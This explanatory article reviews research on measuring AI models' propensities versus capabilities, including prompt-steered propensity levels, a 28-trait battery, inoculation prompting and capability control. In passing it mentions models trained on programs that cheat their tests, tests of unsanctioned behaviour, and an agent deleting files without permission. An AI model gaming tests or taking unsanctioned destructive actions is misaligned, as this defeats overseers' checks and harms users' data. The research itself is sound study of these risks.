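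Here $\ell$ is the model's propensity level and $r$ is half the width of the band. One curve lowers the chance of success when $\ell$ is too low, and the other lowers it when $\ell$ is too high. The denominator makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope $a'$ equals $a + e^{1/r} - 1$, which makes the curves steeper for narrow bands and keeps the chance near one half at the edges.

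In one of their questions, someone has to replace an old car. The red car does 19.2 miles to the gallon, the blue one 14.9 and the yellow one 21.2, so yellow is the right answer. On a scale from −3 (a very strong preference for blue) to +3 (a very strong preference for red), the band for this question runs from −2 to +2. With $a = 1$, the formula gives these chances of choosing the yellow car:

| Propensity level | Chance of success |
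|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −1 or +1 | 90% |
| −2 or +2 | 54% |
| −3 or +3 | 17% |

If the upper edge of the band moves to infinity, the second curve becomes 1, leaving the ordinary formula for capability. Mathematically, then, a capability is a propensity that a model cannot have too much of. The two differ in how the quantity relates to success, which can vary between questions. In another question, a researcher can take a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. The model should take the $500 however cautious it is, so caution works like a capability on this question. Caution counts as a propensity because too much of it leads to the wrong answer on other questions.

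### Steering twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten others with 3 to 70 billion weights. They measured four propensities:

- preferring red to blue
- avoiding risk
- preferring company to solitude
- *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 three-option questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 rated each question's band. Each model then answered the questions without a system prompt and with each of seven system prompts, which asked for preferences ranging from absolute in one direction to absolute in the other. For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the level that made the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

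The measured levels mostly followed the levels requested in the prompts, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Exceptions included a Nemotron model that hardly responded to instructions about introversion (a correlation of 0.12). Without a system prompt, the models differed from one another, and the small model Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, with a level of −2.79.

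### How much the bands helped prediction

To find out whether propensities improve predictions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions that each came with a passage of text. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage, and the model was supposed to notice this. Prompts made the models reluctant to answer, neutral, or too ready to answer. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted success from the 18 capability demands of each question, with or without the question's propensity bands. The scores below are averages across models of the AUC, the chance that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure:

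| Prompted ultracrepidarianism | Capability demands only | With ultracrepidarianism band | With all four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (reluctant) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (too ready) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The gain is small. Out of 100 pairs of one success and one failure, the assessor put about two more in the right order. Individual results varied. For example, under an instruction to answer too readily, the score rose from 0.815 to 0.864 for Gemma 3 but fell from 0.633 to 0.613 for GPT-4o. The ultracrepidarianism band alone did about as well as all four, which suggests that the gain came from the relevant propensity and not just from having more ratings. The band improved prediction even though one of the 18 capability scales already covers recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

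The researchers chose these questions because ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, should affect how models answer them. A harder test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed with propensities in mind, including the American law school and college admission tests. When the assessor had trained on questions from all six, adding the bands made no significant difference (a gain of 0.0015). When it predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. If the second result holds up, it is the more useful one, because people usually need predictions for tasks that differ from the ones they have tested.

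But in both tests the assessors received the bands of the questions, not the propensity levels measured for the models. The results therefore show that knowing which questions are sensitive to a propensity helps, but not that a model's level on one set of questions predicts its behaviour on another, although the paper's abstract claims this. A direct test would measure how readily several models answer when they don't know, and check whether those levels predict which models will invent the most answers on other questions.

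There is better evidence for using a band instead of a single ideal point. A midpoint of 0 can describe both a question on which a propensity makes no difference and one that requires perfect neutrality. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint, the assessor did worse on the 360 questions in all six comparisons, five of which were statistically significant. It also did worse in all three comparisons on benchmarks left out of training, two of which were significant. The losses were again small, between about 0.007 and 0.017.

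### Twenty-eight propensities

Four propensities, one of them a preference for red, are too few to describe a model's character. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides scales and questions for 28 propensities, most of them taken from research on people, including the "Big Five" personality traits, competitiveness, altruism, Machiavellianism, and the need for power. In one example for cooperativeness, a decision-maker can process data in one hour on a shared computer cluster, or work alone for five hours, miss a deadline and lose $500. Only someone who more than mildly dislikes working with others should choose to work alone.

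GPT-4o generated 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then rated the bands without access to the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5 per cent of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent. Agreement within one level varied widely by propensity, at 97.1 per cent for cooperativeness but only 54.4 per cent for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare).

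This agreement shows that two language models read the scales in similar ways, not that the scales measure anything in a model's behaviour. Romero and colleagues did not estimate any model's propensities. They say the quality of the scales will depend on how well the scales predict and explain behaviour. They list the need for power separately from valuing power because psychologists do, but admit that nobody has shown the distinction holds for AI. To justify keeping both, researchers would have to find behaviour that one predicts and the other does not.

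The questions also leave out the formula's most distinctive feature. Every intended band starts at −3 or ends at +3, so each question, unlike the one about the cars, is meant to detect either too much or too little of a propensity, but not both. A full set of questions can still detect both.

### Whether the prompt or the network has the propensity

The most serious objection to these measurements is that the propensities came from system prompts. GPT-4o's risk aversion was −2.16 with one prompt and +2.37 with the opposite prompt. The weights were the same, so neither number describes the network alone. Some prompts even included a decision rule. For strong risk aversion, the rule was to take the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much or the safe one carried a significant loss. A model that follows this rule shows that it can follow instructions, which is a capability.

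Testing without a system prompt does not fully remove the problem, since having no prompt is also a condition of use. A prompt that asked for no preference either way moved Llama 3.2 from −2.79 to +1.33, although the formula fitted its answers badly with that prompt.

The best reply is that the way a network responds to prompts is a fact about the network. A spring's length depends on the load hanging from it, but how far it stretches for each added kilogram depends on the spring. Similarly, a network's weights determine its propensity level under every prompt. Nemotron barely responded to instructions about introversion, while Llama 3.3 followed them almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). If the prompts and questions were the same, only a difference between the networks can explain this. Capability also changes with the prompt, so the same reply applies to it, and the objection does not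 show that capability belongs to the network and propensity to the prompt.

Even under fixed conditions, one number may summarise a network's behaviour poorly. For risk aversion without a system prompt, the formula explained very little of the variation in the answers of eleven of the twelve models, perhaps because models with no strong bias get most of the questions right, which leaves little to explain. Except for Llama 3.2's, the default levels of risk aversion are therefore weak evidence about how the models differ. The formula did much better for ultracrepidarianism.

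Researchers can also study a model's tendencies by changing its situation instead of telling it what to prefer. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the environment in 11 tests of unsanctioned behaviour and measured how much each one affected 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning roughly that they would matter to a system pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the strategic features were no more or less influential in more capable models. The study found some evidence that sensitivity to conflicts between goals is increasing. These experiments measure how a network responds to changes in its input.

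### Whether a skill survives a change of style

Separate measurements of capability and propensity are most useful if a model keeps its skills when its tendencies change. Some training methods depend on this, including *inoculation prompting*, which Anthropic has studied. Developers train a model on flawed examples, such as programs that cheat on their tests, and add an instruction to cheat to every training prompt. They then use the model without that instruction, hoping it will keep the programming skill but not the habit of cheating.

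A small exploratory experiment tested how far skills carry over between styles of answering. The researcher trained a model on two tasks at once, each with its own style, and then asked for each task in the other style. The three pairs of styles were bold or plain type, hedging or confident, and with or without step-by-step reasoning.

One task was to answer questions about events in 2024, and another was to solve chess puzzles. In the third, the prompt assigned numbers to several Greek letters and colours to several numbers. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and give the colour for the result. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, the answer was the colour for 5. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from the training examples. The assignments changed every time, so it could not memorise the answers.

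The main results are for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On the questions about events and the colour task, its skill carried over almost completely between bold and plain answers, and between hedging and confident ones. But after learning to answer the questions about events with reasoning, the model did increasingly badly when it had to answer without reasoning, even though the questions did not seem to require any. On chess, there was a substantial gap even between bold and plain answers, and performance in the untrained style began to fall after about 5,000 training steps.

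So a capability measured in one style may predict performance in another style well on easy tasks but poorly on hard ones. The evidence is weak. Chess differed from the other tasks in several ways besides difficulty, including the length of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, roughly half of the questions about events were not new, so the model may already have known some of the answers. It also often ignored the instruction to switch styles, and the researcher discarded results once it followed the instruction less than half of the time. This left almost no results for chess with and without reasoning. The training used only example answers, whereas AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach new skills.

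Any such gap is also hard to interpret, because asking for the other style changes the prompt as well as the style. Riché and Warncke examined seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and warn that differences between training prompts and test prompts can mislead researchers about what a model has learned. A model might do worse at chess in plain type because it has never seen that request together with a chess puzzle, rather than because its skill depends on bold type. Researchers could check this by rewording the request for the trained style and seeing whether performance falls by as much.

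### "Cannot" and "will not"

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something dangerous, or because it can but will not. These claims need different evidence, even though both are about the same function.

The claim that a model cannot do something has to hold over a wide elicitation set, including whatever a determined attacker could realistically try. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat meeting this standard, which they call *capability control*, as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment aims to make models follow human intentions and values, so the right behaviour often depends on context. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits meant to hold in every context. Under such a limit, a model would never give detailed guidance on making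 a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asked and whatever reason they gave.

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Training on examples of refusal mostly suppresses it. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove it, but the knowledge sometimes comes back. The researchers therefore recommend several layers of protection, from filtering the training data to checking a product's inputs and outputs.

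An ability level can provide a useful additional reason to believe that a model cannot do a task, which a failed search for a working prompt cannot establish by itself. If a task has a difficulty of 6, a model has a level of 2, and $a$ is 1, the formula gives the model a 1.8 per cent chance of success. If the best known elicitation method raises the model's level by 1, the chance is still only 4.7 per cent. The same help would raise the chance for a model with a level of 5 from 27 to 50 per cent, so a developer should be much less confident that this model cannot do the task, even if it has failed every attempt so far. This reasoning works only if the formula holds at difficulties well above those that the evaluators tested.

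Anyone who claims that a model will not do something must forecast how people will use it. Suppose that a model deletes files without permission in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary requests, but in 1 of every 100 long tasks it carries out as an agent. If long tasks make up 0.1 per cent of requests, it does this in about 2 of every 100,000 requests. If they grow to 10 per cent, it does so in about 101. At ten million requests a day, daily incidents would rise from about 200 to about 10,000 with no change to the weights.

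Such a forecast covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, and it goes out of date as people find new uses for the model. A developer who relies on it has to track how people use the model after release and measure its behaviour again when that use changes.
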